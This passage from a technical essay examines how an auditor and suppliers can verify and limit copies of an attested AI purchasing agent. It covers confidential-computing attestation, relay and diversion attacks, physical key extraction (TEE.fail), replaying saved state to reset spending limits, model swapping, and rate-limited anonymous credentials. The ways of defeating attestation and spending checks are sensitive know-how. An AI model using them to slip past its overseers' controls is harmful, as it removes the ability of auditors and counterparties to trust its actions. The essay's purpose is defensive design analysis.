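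On servers, the isolated program is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system running in memory that the processor encrypts. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Lindemeer's administrators can switch off such a machine or disconnect it, but can't read its memory or alter its code.

### From launch to credential

Suppose Norrvik tested Lindemeer's agent as one package, containing an operating system, the agent software, the system prompt and the 140-gigabyte file of weights. Norrvik now wants to issue an audit credential that only this package can use:

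1. Lindemeer starts the package on a server with TDX. The processor hashes the first piece of software it loads. Each piece then hashes the next one before starting it, and the agent software hashes the weights.
2. The agent software generates a key pair inside the protected memory, with a private key x and a public key X.
3. Norrvik sends a challenge n. The agent software asks the processor for a report and supplies the hash H(X, n), which goes into a field that programs may fill as they like.
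4. The processor signs the report. It contains the measurement of the loaded software, H(X, n) and the version of the processor's own firmware.
5. Norrvik follows the certificates for the signing key back to Intel, compares the measurement with the one from its audit, and checks that H(X, n) matches the key and the challenge.
6. Norrvik signs a credential that contains the audit claims and X.

The hashes from the first step go into a register R that software can update only by the rule

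R′ = H(R, h),

where h is the hash of the next piece. The final value is the measurement, which covers the system prompt as well as the weights. At two gigabytes a second, hashing the weights takes 70 seconds, once per launch.

The supplier then checks Norrvik's signature and sends a challenge of its own, which only the holder of x can answer. It doesn't have to understand Intel's reports.

The usual names for these parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here Lindemeer's server. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. In the valve order, Norrvik is the RFC's verifier and the supplier is the relying party. Intel is an endorser because it vouches for the hardware.

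Birkholz and colleagues compare this arrangement to a passport, which a citizen obtains once and shows at many borders. They also describe a background-check model, in which the supplier would forward the raw report to Norrvik. The supplier would get a fresh answer for each order, but Norrvik would learn who Lindemeer trades with.

### What the report establishes

The report ties the key to one launch of known software on genuine hardware. It shows that after Norrvik sent its challenge, an Intel-certified processor was running a virtual machine started from the audited package, and that software inside the machine had requested a report on X.

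Norrvik may also have read the agent software and found that it never releases x and signs only orders that its own model has written. In that case, every later signature under X comes from that launch and that model, which a security chip can't guarantee.

The measurement is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. If Lindemeer sent Norrvik a finished package without the source code, Norrvik could recognise the package again but couldn't rule out a hidden instruction to export the key.

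The measurement also describes the program only as it was at startup, so a machine that has been running for three weeks produces the same measurement as one that started this morning. A challenge doesn't reveal the difference because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it shows when the processor signed the claims but not when it collected them. Since startup, the agent may have read a malicious web page or filled its memory with mistakes. If an attacker takes control of the agent through a bug in its software, the measurement stays the same and the attacker can use x.

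### Adding the GPU

A model with 70 billion weights runs too slowly on an ordinary processor, so a graphics processor (GPU) with its own memory does most of the work. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode to protect that work.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of that mode, NVIDIA builds a unique secret into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it combines the secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key. Software in the confidential virtual machine requests a report from the GPU, follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA and checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It then compares up to 64 measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes. The virtual machine and the GPU also establish session keys, because all traffic between them crosses hardware the operator controls.

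The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings but not the model, so the agent software on the main processor has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU. It must also refuse a GPU that fails the checks. *C8s* (2026), a design for running many confidential machines as a cluster, therefore treats the main processor as the anchor of trust and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report. In RFC 9334's terms, the server is a composite device and the main processor is its lead attester.

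The study found that commands to the GPU are encrypted but most of the data describing them is not. A hostile operator could see which operations are in progress and might be able to reorder or drop some. The researchers couldn't assess the part that runs the computations, because NVIDIA doesn't publish that part's source code.

### What it costs to run

Protection slows a model down, mainly because the traffic between the main processor and the GPU needs encryption. The measurements differ widely:

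- Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% in throughput on an NVIDIA H100. The loss shrank when the GPU handled more requests at once.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on the same type of GPU. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (word fragments) a second, and one with 30 billion fell from 994 to 820. These are losses of 15% and 17%. The paper gives them as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure. The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%.
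- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report 1–3% on the newer B200 with well-tuned software, and 30–40% with standard software or unfavourable workloads. Training cost 10–13%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also explain how the slowdown depends on the software. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test program that sent 181 commands for every step, each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, the slowdown fell to 4%.

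Even the worst of these figures would add little to the cost of an €18,000 order, but they matter more to a company that serves models to millions of users.

### When a laboratory runs the weights

Most operators don't have the weights of the model they use. Lindemeer would typically run the agent software, with its instructions, tools and memory, and send each question to a laboratory that runs the model. A report from Lindemeer's server then covers only the agent software.

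The two halves can be joined if both run in protected machines. The laboratory's machine generates a key pair and obtains a report containing the hash of its public key. Lindemeer's agent software checks that report, including the measurement of the model, and opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the laboratory's private key can read. It sends questions only over that connection. Because this rule is part of the software that Norrvik measured, the report from Lindemeer's server indirectly covers the laboratory's model too. Birkholz and colleagues allow for one attester to evaluate another's evidence and pass on the result.

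The laboratory may update its servers every week, and each update changes the measurement. Norrvik can't rebuild the agent package every time, so the agent software would need to accept any measurement on a list that Norrvik signs and keeps up to date. Norrvik also has to know what each measurement stands for. A laboratory that keeps its software secret can tell Norrvik which model a measurement belongs to, but then the audit partly depends on the laboratory's word. If the laboratory doesn't offer attestation, the chain ends at Lindemeer's server.

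Alternatively, the laboratory could send Lindemeer the encrypted weights. RFC 9334 describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer releases the decryption key only to a device that has passed attestation. A single report would then cover the agent and the model, but the weights, the laboratory's most valuable property, would be on a machine it does not own.

### Second launches and restored states

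Lindemeer can start the audited package on two machines. Both produce the same measurement but have different keys, and Norrvik can sign a credential for each. The supplier can tell the two apart by their keys, but it can't tell from one key how many others exist.

Identical measurements also allow a diversion attack, described in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), in which someone redirects a connection to a second machine with the same measurement. A supplier that checks only the measurement could start negotiating with one agent and finish with another that has no record of the agreed price. The supplier can prevent this by checking that the key is still X.

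Restored states are harder to deal with. Lindemeer can't copy the protected memory to another server and continue there, because the processor encrypts it with its own key. But an agent must keep its memory when its server restarts, so the software saves an encrypted copy to disk. Lindemeer controls the disk, so although it can't read or change the file, it can keep old versions and give the agent any of them.

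Suppose Anna de Wit limits the agent's spending to €20,000 for the month, and the agent keeps the count. It orders valves for €18,000 on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Lindemeer restarts the machine with Monday's file, and the agent's count shows €20,000 left to spend. The measurement is still correct, since the package hasn't changed. Lindemeer could also give Monday's file to two machines at once and get two agents with the same memories.

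If the saved file includes x, both of those agents have the same key, so the copying argument fully applies to them. Restoring a saved random-number generator can also make BBS proofs repeat masks. At every launch, the agent software should therefore generate a new key and new random numbers, and obtain a new credential. This prevents reuse of the key but not of an old spending record, because a protected machine can't detect from an old file alone that a newer one exists.

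Cloud providers also move running virtual machines between servers, for example for repairs. Intel and AMD support this for confidential machines, and their reports indicate whether a machine permits it. Norrvik should either reject packages that permit it or examine the software that handles the move, since a faulty move could leave two running copies with the same key.

### Forwarded questions

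An attested program can still get its answers from elsewhere. If the agent software reads its model's address from a settings file that isn't part of the measurement, Lindemeer could load the audited weights, obtain a valid report, and then change the address to a cheaper model's. Norrvik has to make sure the measurement covers every such setting. It also has to check the agent's tools, because an agent that is allowed to search the web or run programs can probably reach another model through them.

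The opposite trick is harder to prevent. Lindemeer could let a cheap, unaudited agent do all the negotiating and then send the audited one a single instruction to order 400 brass valves from a particular supplier for €18,000. The audited model writes the order, and its software signs it. Every claim in the credential is true, but another model made the decisions that Norrvik's audit was supposed to cover. Norrvik could require the agent software to conduct the entire negotiation itself, under the measured system prompt. Even then, the agent has to take instructions from Lindemeer, and the software can't detect whether a person or another model typed them.

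### Borrowed reports

In a relay attack, a machine presents another machine's report as its own. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes how a malicious program passes the request for evidence to a genuine, correctly configured machine and returns that machine's report. A checker that looks only at the signature and the measurement will accept the report.

Putting the key's hash in the report prevents the simple version of the attack, because Lindemeer's unaudited agent can pass on the report for X but can't sign anything with x. However, much of the software that protects web traffic uses a separate key for the encrypted connection, so the checker must also establish that the connection ends inside the attested machine. Otherwise, an intermediary could relay the challenge to that machine, return its answer, and still read or change everything that follows.

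In March 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) listed a flaw of this type in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in protected machines. Cocos AI tied its evidence to a temporary key but not to the connection, so anyone who obtained the key could relay the evidence to a different connection. A draft from the IETF (2026) argues that evidence exchanged while a connection is still being set up may never give strong protection by itself. An IETF draft from the month before calls attested connections one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Sakurai is less worried, arguing that in well-built systems the attack requires a private key to leak from the protected machine, which in turn requires a physical attack on the hardware.

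*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes tying the evidence to a one-time public value Y that the server generates for each connection. The report contains a hash of Y, which the client checks against the Y it has just received, so a report made for any other connection doesn't match.

*A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity* (Okutomi, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. Both ends of an encrypted connection can compute a secret value K that no other connection shares. In Okutomi's design, K also depends on the intended recipient, the task, a fresh challenge and a hash of the document that grants the agent its authority. The attestation report contains a hash of K and of the public key used for the connection. An intermediary between the supplier and the attested agent has a separate connection to each, with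 different values of K, so the supplier rejects the report.

Okutomi addresses a broader problem he calls context diversion, in which each piece of evidence is valid but the pieces don't belong together. For example, an agent might present a permission for one customer, a report from another agent on the same server, and a proof from yesterday's task. Under his rule, the checker accepts an agent only if all the pieces describe the same interaction, and it bases its expectations on its own policy, never on what the agent says about itself. The draft leaves message formats to other specifications, so two companies can't yet connect their agents using it alone. It also needs a separate solution where a company's gateway decrypts incoming traffic before passing it to the agent, because the agent and the supplier then don't share a connection.

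These methods protect the two ends of a connection from someone in the middle. None of them stops Lindemeer from deliberately relaying instructions through the audited agent, for example by dictating an order to it.

### TEE.fail

Everything so far assumes that no one can extract the processor's secrets. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server can. *TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, summarises the results. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 because they used parts from second-hand marketplaces.

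The underlying weakness is that current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times, so an observer can learn from the repetition. Intel's older design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte.

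The researchers took a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date and recovered from it a key that Intel uses to certify reports. The key let them sign a report for any program, even one running outside protected memory. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own workload ran without protection. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine despite a feature AMD had added to counter an earlier attack of this type.

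Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's technology is still not meant to withstand such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no countermeasures. The Hacker News (2025) reported at the time that there was no evidence of criminal use. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

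The makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and wants protection from hackers and curious administrators. It doesn't help a supplier that wants protection from Lindemeer. If the server is in Lindemeer's building, Lindemeer has both physical access and the strongest reason to cheat, and the equipment for an attack costs less than a tenth of one valve order. After a single successful attack, Lindemeer could sign reports for any number of agents, running any model on any hardware. Norrvik couldn't tell these reports from genuine ones until Intel revoked the stolen key.

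### Proving where the machine is

The processors haven't changed since, but the checks around them have. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. He proposes that Norrvik also ask who has custody of the machine, because an attacker needs physical access to attach anything to it.

His system, TEE Anchor, uses each processor's unique identifier, which appears in the report or its accompanying certificates. A data centre records the identifiers of its own machines and signs a certificate for each. Norrvik compares the identifier in the report with the one in the data centre's certificate. A report relayed from a different machine fails this check. A report forged with a stolen signing key also fails, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The check added about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware. If a machine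 leaves the building, the data centre can withdraw that machine's certificate without waiting for Intel.

Intel is working on something similar. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members add machines by majority vote.

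For the valve order, it matters who signs the statement. Sakurai stresses that any organisation can certify its own machines, but a certificate from Lindemeer would only confirm that the server is held by Lindemeer, the party the supplier is worried about. The signature has to come from an independent data centre, and the supplier then depends on that company's locks, staff and willingness to refuse a customer who asks for unsupervised access to the hardware.

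### SPIFFE, PTV and checks in software

Many companies already identify their programs with SPIFFE, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends for AI agents. In a typical installation, a helper program on each server uses the operating system to identify the program requesting a certificate, checks it against a list (of approved container images, for instance) and gives it a short-lived certificate. This works well against outsiders and mix-ups between a company's own programs. But the operator controls the helper, the list and the operating system, so the certificate doesn't protect an outside supplier from the operator.

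SPIFFE can be combined with protected hardware. Sakurai cites a 2023 extension that checks the report from an AMD confidential machine before issuing a certificate. Other programs then rely on the certificate without seeing the report, much as the supplier relies on Norrvik.

Damodaran (2026), in *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, starts from the problem that SPIFFE doesn't verify what model an agent is running. In PTV, the agent proves that a hash of its configuration matches the value on record, without revealing the configuration. A security chip such as a TPM anchors the proof. In a prototype, a proof took about 187 milliseconds to compute and was under 300 bytes long. Computing it is far faster than proving a model's computation because the proof covers only a hash.

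The draft acknowledges that its scheme doesn't detect whether someone has replaced or retrained the weights since the agent was enrolled, or whether a malicious prompt has changed the agent's behaviour. Damodaran warns that a valid attestation for an agent that has drifted is a false signal. He recommends that suppliers in high-stakes cases demand a fresh attestation for each decision, no more than 300 seconds old. Even a fresh attestation from a TPM relies on other software because, as Birkholz and colleagues explain, the TPM only records the measurements that software sends it. A TPM also doesn't isolate the agent's memory, so an administrator could alter the program after the measurement. The first version of the draft expired on 7 October 2026.

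*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), published in November, describes an experiment that shows why the measurement is useful. The experiment simulated organisations whose agents send each other requests, and secretly swapped one agent's model. The swap passed every identity check because the key and certificate stayed the same. When the software also compared the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, it stopped the swap every time. But the comparison ran inside the same program as the agents, with no hardware report, so the result applies to an operator that reports its model honestly and has suffered an intrusion or made a mistake. An operator that swaps the model on purpose could report the old one.

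### What a report gives away

Attestation can undo the privacy that BBS signatures provide. The processor's identifier, which Sakurai uses to locate machines, is the same in every report. If Lindemeer's agent sent its report with each of ten price requests, the suppliers could compare identifiers and see that all ten came from one server. The measurement is nearly as revealing, because it covers Lindemeer's system prompt, which no other company is likely to use.

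The passport model avoids this. Only Norrvik sees the report, and the supplier sees a credential stating that the agent passed. The credential can't reveal X to the supplier, since X would link the requests just as well, but blind BBS offers a replacement. The agent software generates the secret number u inside the protected memory. It hashes C, the point that hides u, together with Norrvik's challenge, and the report contains this hash instead of the hash for X. Norrvik checks the report and signs the credential without learning u.

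When the agent requests a price, its software computes a BBS proof that reveals the auditor and hides u. The supplier learns that a program which passed Norrvik's check is making the request, but learns nothing about the processor, the measurement or the key. Norrvik knows which machine received the credential but can't recognise its proofs. A confidential virtual machine runs ordinary software, so it can compute the BBS proof without the extra device proof that a phone's chip requires.

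The drawback is that the supplier has to rely on a check that Norrvik made earlier. Unless the hardware supports something like Direct Anonymous Attestation, the supplier can't demand a new report for its own challenge without seeing the identifier. Norrvik could keep the check recent by repeating it every night and issuing credentials that last a day. For an order, Lindemeer gives its name anyway, so the supplier can ask for a fresh report that covers the order.

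## Detecting and limiting copies

Attested hardware makes copying harder but can't make it impossible. A supplier can instead assume that copies exist and try either to detect them or to ensure that an extra copy gives no advantage.

### Counting signatures

Passkeys include a simple way to detect a copied private key. They follow the W3C's WebAuthn standard, whose third version became a Recommendation on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. Each signed login contains a signature counter. A security key that uses the counter raises it with every signature, and the website stores the last value it received. If a login has a value no higher than the stored one, two devices may be using the same private key.

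Suppose a thief copies the key and the counter of Lindemeer's agent when the counter is at 412. The agent then places an order with the counter value 413. When the thief contacts the same supplier, his copy also sends 413, and the check fails. If he skips ahead to 1,000, his request succeeds, but the agent's next order fails. He can stay hidden only by using numbers that the agent has skipped at this supplier, perhaps because it used 414 to 420 elsewhere, so he has to know how often the agent signs. If he deals only with a different supplier, both suppliers see rising numbers and neither detects the copy.

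A mismatch doesn't show whether the copy or the original sent the request. The W3C discussion *Should race condition be added as a reason for a signature counter* notes that a mismatch can also occur without a copy, when two requests sent at nearly the same time arrive in the wrong order. This could happen often with an agent that does several things at once. The standard lets the website decide how to respond. Firstyear (2021), a developer commenting on that rule, warns against storing the lower number after a mismatch, because that would let the copy pass next time.

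Adam Langley, a cryptographer, thinks counters do more harm than good. Langley (2017) called them an unreliable signal and pointed out that two services could match their users by comparing how the counters rise. His blog post *Signature counters* (ImperialViolet, 2023) explains that many security keys use one counter for all websites. He also argues that rejecting a single login is pointless, because the attacker can try again with a higher number and the real user will assume a glitch and try again too. A website would have to lock the account and investigate instead. The sites Langley has seen checking the counter treat a mismatch as a temporary error, and he has never heard of a counter catching an attack. Passkeys that synchronise between devices have no counter, because the devices would have to agree on its value.

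Ganesan nevertheless puts a counter in every request his Agent Authenticator signs, and has the service revoke the key if the number does not increase. This is the firm response that Langley considers necessary, but two requests arriving out of order could cause a legitimate agent's key to be revoked. A thief with a copied key could also trigger the revocation on purpose.

Counters work best against thieves. They won't reveal copies that Lindemeer itself runs if all of them, even fifty, take their numbers from one shared counter, because every supplier will still see a rising sequence.

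### One live session at a time

An online registry can go further and allow only one live session per credential. It does this with leases, which are permissions that end by themselves unless the holder renews them. Suppose the credential service runs a registry with 60-second leases:

1. When the agent starts, its software generates a session key pair and proves to the registry that it controls the credential's key.
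2. If nobody else has a lease on that credential, the registry signs one. It contains the session's public key, the end time and a number higher than that of any earlier lease.
3. The software renews the lease every 20 seconds.
4. The supplier accepts an order only if the session key signed it and the lease is still valid.

The registry refuses to start a session for a second copy until the first one stops renewing. Someone who copies the agent while it is running also gets the session key, so the registry returns a new random number with each renewal, which the software must send back the next time. Both copies know the current number, but only the first to renew receives the next one. The other copy can continue for at most 60 seconds. Many OAuth servers use the same method to detect stolen refresh tokens, the long-lived tokens that programs exchange for new access tokens.

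Every agent then depends on the registry. If it fails, all the agents stop within a minute, unless suppliers agree to accept expired leases, in which case copies can run side by side until it recovers. A backup registry in another city still leaves a problem, because each registry could grant a lease to a different copy if the connection between them breaks. To prevent this, the service can run three registries and require two of them to approve each lease, but an agent that can reach only one then has to stop. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that no system can both answer every request and keep its records consistent while its network is split.

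Clock differences cause smaller problems. If the supplier's clock runs five seconds behind the registry's, the supplier will accept an old lease for five seconds after it expires on the registry's clock, so the registry should wait briefly before granting the next one. The lease number also helps, because a supplier that has seen lease 58 can refuse anything signed under lease 57.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for an €18,000 order. But a lease limits only the number of sessions, so fifty copies can share one session if they send all their messages through one program. The registry's operator also sees when each agent is running, and if the lease names the credential, the ten suppliers could link Lindemeer's anonymous price requests to one another.

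### A limit that keeps honest agents anonymous

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) presents an efficient way to limit a credential's use without identifying its holder. The holder can authenticate up to n times in each period, such as an hour, but going over the limit reveals their identity. One example is car sensors that report road conditions without revealing where each car is. The limit is meant to prevent a captured sensor from flooding the system with false reports. The other example is a computer game that a million people might try to play with one licence.

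To join, Lindemeer's wallet generates a private key x and gives the credential service the public key X = xG. As with a pseudonym, the wallet and the service jointly create a seed s that only the wallet knows. The service then signs s and x without seeing either. The wallet joins only once and can then use the credential up to n times in each period.

The wallet uses the seed in a function that turns a number m into a point on the curve:

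F(m) = (1/(s + m))G.

To anyone who doesn't know s, the results look like random points. The number m packs together a label (0 or 1), the period t and the number j of the use within that period, which runs from 0 to n − 1. I will write the result as F(0, t, j) or F(1, t, j). When the agent contacts a supplier, four things happen:

1. The supplier sends a random number R.
2. The wallet computes a serial number S = F(0, t, j) and a tag E = X + R·F(1, t, j).
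3. It sends S and E with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that j is within the limit and that the wallet computed both points correctly from an x and an s that the service signed.
4. The supplier checks the proof and looks for S in its records. If S is new, it stores S, E and R and answers the request. The wallet adds one to j.

There are only n valid serial numbers per period, so a holder that authenticates n + 1 times must repeat one. The repeated use has the same S, x and F(1, t, j) but a different random number R′ and therefore a different tag E′. Subtracting the two tags removes X:

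F(1, t, j) = (E − E′)/(R − R′).

The supplier can then compute X = E − R·F(1, t, j), and the service can look up who registered X.

An example with ordinary numbers in place of the points shows why a single use does not reveal X. Suppose X is 20, F(1, t, j) is 7 and R is 3, so the tag is 20 + 3 × 7 = 41. The supplier sees 41 and 3, which fit any value of X. If the agent repeats the serial number and the supplier sends 5, the tag is 55. The supplier can then divide the difference between the tags, 14, by 5 − 3 to get 7, and calculate that X is 41 − 3 × 7 = 20.

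As long as an agent never repeats a serial number, the suppliers and the credential service can't link its visits, even if they pool their records. This assumes they can't feasibly recover s from a serial number, which they could do with a large quantum computer.

The scheme was also fast for its time. For each use, the wallet performs 35 of the slow operations on which such schemes depend, or 13 if the limit is one use per period. Camenisch and colleagues compare this with an earlier scheme by Ivan Damgård, Kasper Dupont and Michael Pedersen, which allowed only one use per period and needed 1,417 operations to reduce the chance of successful cheating to about one in a million.

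### Mistakes, clocks and punishment

An honest agent can repeat a serial number by accident. A sensor might restart and lose the record that it has already sent a report, and an agent restored from an old saved state would lose it in the same way. Camenisch and colleagues therefore describe a version that tolerates up to m repeats in a period such as a month. After one repeat, suppliers can link the duplicates to each other but not to a name.

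To make this work, the scheme adds m more unknown values to each tag and keeps them the same all month. Suppose m is 3. Three repeated serial numbers give the suppliers six tags, and therefore six equations. These contain seven unknowns: X, the three monthly values and one value for each serial number. A fourth repeat brings the total to eight equations with eight unknowns, so the suppliers can solve for X. An operator could still make three repeats on 31 March and three more on 1 April. A stricter version, which checks every run of consecutive periods, prevents this but makes each proof longer.

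The parties also have to agree on the period. An agent that could use "10 o'clock" with one supplier and "11 o'clock" with another at the same moment would get extra uses. A dishonest supplier could also announce the same period twice. An honest agent would then start again from j = 0, repeat its serial numbers and expose itself. The wallet should therefore refuse any period it has already finished.

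In one extension, the wallet gives the service an encrypted copy of its seed when joining. A repeated serial number reveals the value that decrypts the copy, so the service can recognise every use the agent has made or will make. Another extension lets an outsider check that a repeat happened, so suppliers can't falsely accuse an honest company. But if a thief's copy caused the repeat, the calculation still identifies Lindemeer, because the thief is using Lindemeer's x.

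### A hundred uses an hour

Suppose the limit is 100 uses an hour and all suppliers compare serial numbers. The table shows what they would notice if Lindemeer ran one or more copies of its agent.

| Copies and the serial numbers they use | Total uses | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, 0 to 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Two copies, both 0 to 59 | 120 | 60 |
| Two copies, 0 to 59 and 40 to 99 | 120 | 20 |
| Two copies, 0 to 49 and 50 to 99 | 100 | 0 |
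| A hundred copies, one number each | 100 | 0 |

Two copies that make 60 requests each in an hour must repeat at least 20 serial numbers, because only 100 are available. Standard wallet software starts each hour at 0, so uncoordinated copies repeat a number as soon as both have made a request. A thief could try to avoid this by picking numbers at random, but if he and Lindemeer's agent each make only ten requests in an hour, he still has about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of the agent's numbers.

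An operator that controls both copies can avoid collisions by telling one to use the numbers up to 49 and the other to use the rest. The copies never have to communicate again. The suppliers then see 100 valid, unrelated serial numbers, as they would from a single busy agent. The scheme therefore does not show how many instances share a credential, but it does limit their total activity, so Lindemeer gains no extra uses by running more copies.

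The limit also discourages lending credentials. Camenisch and colleagues note that the signed credential can include other attributes with little overhead, so it could contain Norrvik's audit claim as well as the seed. If Lindemeer then rented its audit status to a smaller pump maker, every price request the borrower made would count against Lindemeer's limit.

### What suppliers have to share

All this assumes that suppliers compare their records. If each keeps its own list, two copies can show the same serial number to two suppliers and nobody will notice. A shared database solves this, and it doesn't have to be very large. With 20,000 agents making 100 requests an hour, it would receive two million serial numbers an hour. At 32 bytes each, that is 64 megabytes, which the database can delete once the suppliers have checked that hour's uses.

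Suppliers can check the database before or after they answer a request. Checking first stops a repeated use, but it adds a delay and makes every supplier depend on the database. Two copies could also send the same serial number to two suppliers at the same time, so the database has to look up and store each number in one indivisible step. Checking afterwards lets suppliers answer faster and keep answering during an outage, and a repeat will still reveal X. This is probably enough for a price request, but a supplier that ships valves on credit would rather check first.

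The serial numbers look random, but the database operator can also see which supplier submitted each one and when. If ten suppliers each submit a number within a few seconds, one agent probably contacted them all. Suppliers could hide the timing by sending their lists once an hour, but copies could then go unnoticed for up to an hour. Suppliers must also accept that the operator can see how many enquiries they get.

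Giving each supplier a separate limit, with the supplier's name as part of the period, avoids sharing altogether. An agent then gets 100 uses an hour at each supplier, and two copies that deal with different suppliers never collide.

### Rate-limited credentials today

Recent designs apply the same ideas to web traffic. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, use almost the same formula for their serial numbers, which they call tags. With a secret number m₁ and a point T computed from the context (a public text such as the website and the date), the tag for use j is

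(1/(m₁ + j))T.

The server stores every tag and rejects repeats. A repeated tag links the two uses but doesn't reveal a name, so the server can block overuse but can't punish it. For a limit of 100, each proof takes about 1.3 kilobytes. Only the server that issued the credential can check the proof, because checking requires that server's private key. Engineers at Apple and Cloudflare created the design, but the IETF working group has dropped it. The draft by Yun and colleagues has expired, and the IETF has listed it as a dead document since September 2026.

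*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) proposes something closer to prepaid credit. An agent holds a token with a hidden balance and a hidden one-time number. To spend 50 of its 1,000 credits, it reveals the one-time number and proves that the balance is at least 50. The issuer checks that nobody has used the number before, then signs a new token for the remaining 950 without seeing the balance or the new one-time number. The issuer can't link the two tokens, even with a quantum computer.

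Replacing the token after each spend makes copying harder to exploit. If a thief copies a token, whoever spends first gets the new one, and the other holds a token whose serial number has already been used. Two copies run by one operator can't divide the balance in advance, as they could divide a fixed set of serial numbers from 0 to 99. They have to pass the latest token back and forth, so only one can spend at a time. But an operator can arrange this without much difficulty by having both copies use the same wallet program.

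As with a lease, the thief may be able to continue while the honest agent is shut out, and a lost message can look like theft. If the issuer records the one-time number but its reply never arrives, an honest agent has no usable token. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require issuers to keep replies for a while so that agents can fetch them again.

Credit tokens could also enforce a monthly limit of €20,000, which Lindemeer's agent could otherwise exceed by ordering from several suppliers at once. The agent would receive 20,000 credits and spend one per euro. After an €18,000 order it would have 2,000 left, so a second order of that size would fail, however many copies were running. Restoring Monday's saved state wouldn't bring back the spent credits, because the issuer would already have recorded the one-time number. All ten suppliers would have to pass the tokens they receive to the issuer,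 which would learn the amount and time of every order but not which agent had placed it.

### When a limit is all a supplier needs

For many purposes, the number of copies doesn't matter. A supplier that answers price requests wants to avoid thousands of pointless enquiries, and 100 requests from one agent take as much work to answer as one request from each of 100 agents. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that bots harm websites mainly by operating on a scale that people can't, so a site that could verify each visitor was under a limit wouldn't need to identify the visitor.

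A limit works only if the holder can't easily get another credential. If the credential service gave Lindemeer fifty credentials, Lindemeer could make 5,000 requests an hour. Mozilla therefore wants to tie each limit to something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. For companies, an entry in the trade register would be enough.

Mozilla's proposal, developed with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others, relies on an organisation that already knows the user to vouch for them by issuing a token. The user exchanges this token for a rate-limited credential from a "moderator". Several websites can share a moderator and therefore a limit, and the moderator can lower the allowance of a visitor that misbehaves. An AI agent could use its user's credential and share their allowance, or its operator could vouch for it.

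The moderator learns only that some organisation on its list vouched for the visitor. This protects privacy but means every new visitor gets the same starting allowance, which has to suit the least reliable organisation on the list. Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT was not yet operating at the end of July 2026.

Belshaw, in *Securing Verifiable Credentials for a world of agentic AI*, suggests combining verifiable credentials with PACT, so that the credential shows what the holder is qualified to do and PACT limits how often the holder can do it. The credential and the PACT allowance would have to contain the same secret. Otherwise, an operator could combine one audit certificate with fifty allowances.

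A well-chosen limit can replace a count of instances. If a website wants one review per customer, it can set the limit to one and use the product's name as the period, and a thousand copies of an agent can still post only one review. But a limit doesn't help when the concern is the copies themselves. If Norrvik approved the agent on condition that an employee supervises it, fifty copies sharing 100 uses an hour would break that condition without exceeding the limit. And if Norrvik finds a dangerous fault, revoking the credential stops every copy from using it but doesn't show whether any are still running.

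### Credentials that physics forbids copying

In theory, a credential could be impossible to copy. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit can also be in a combination of the two, which I will write as 0 + 1, leaving out the scaling factors. Suppose a machine could copy quantum bits, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that a machine acts on each part of a combination separately, so it would turn 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. But two real copies would be

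(0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 00 + 01 + 10 + 11.

The no-cloning theorem shows that no machine can copy every possible state of a quantum bit. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published it in 1982, and Dennis Dieks published it independently the same year.

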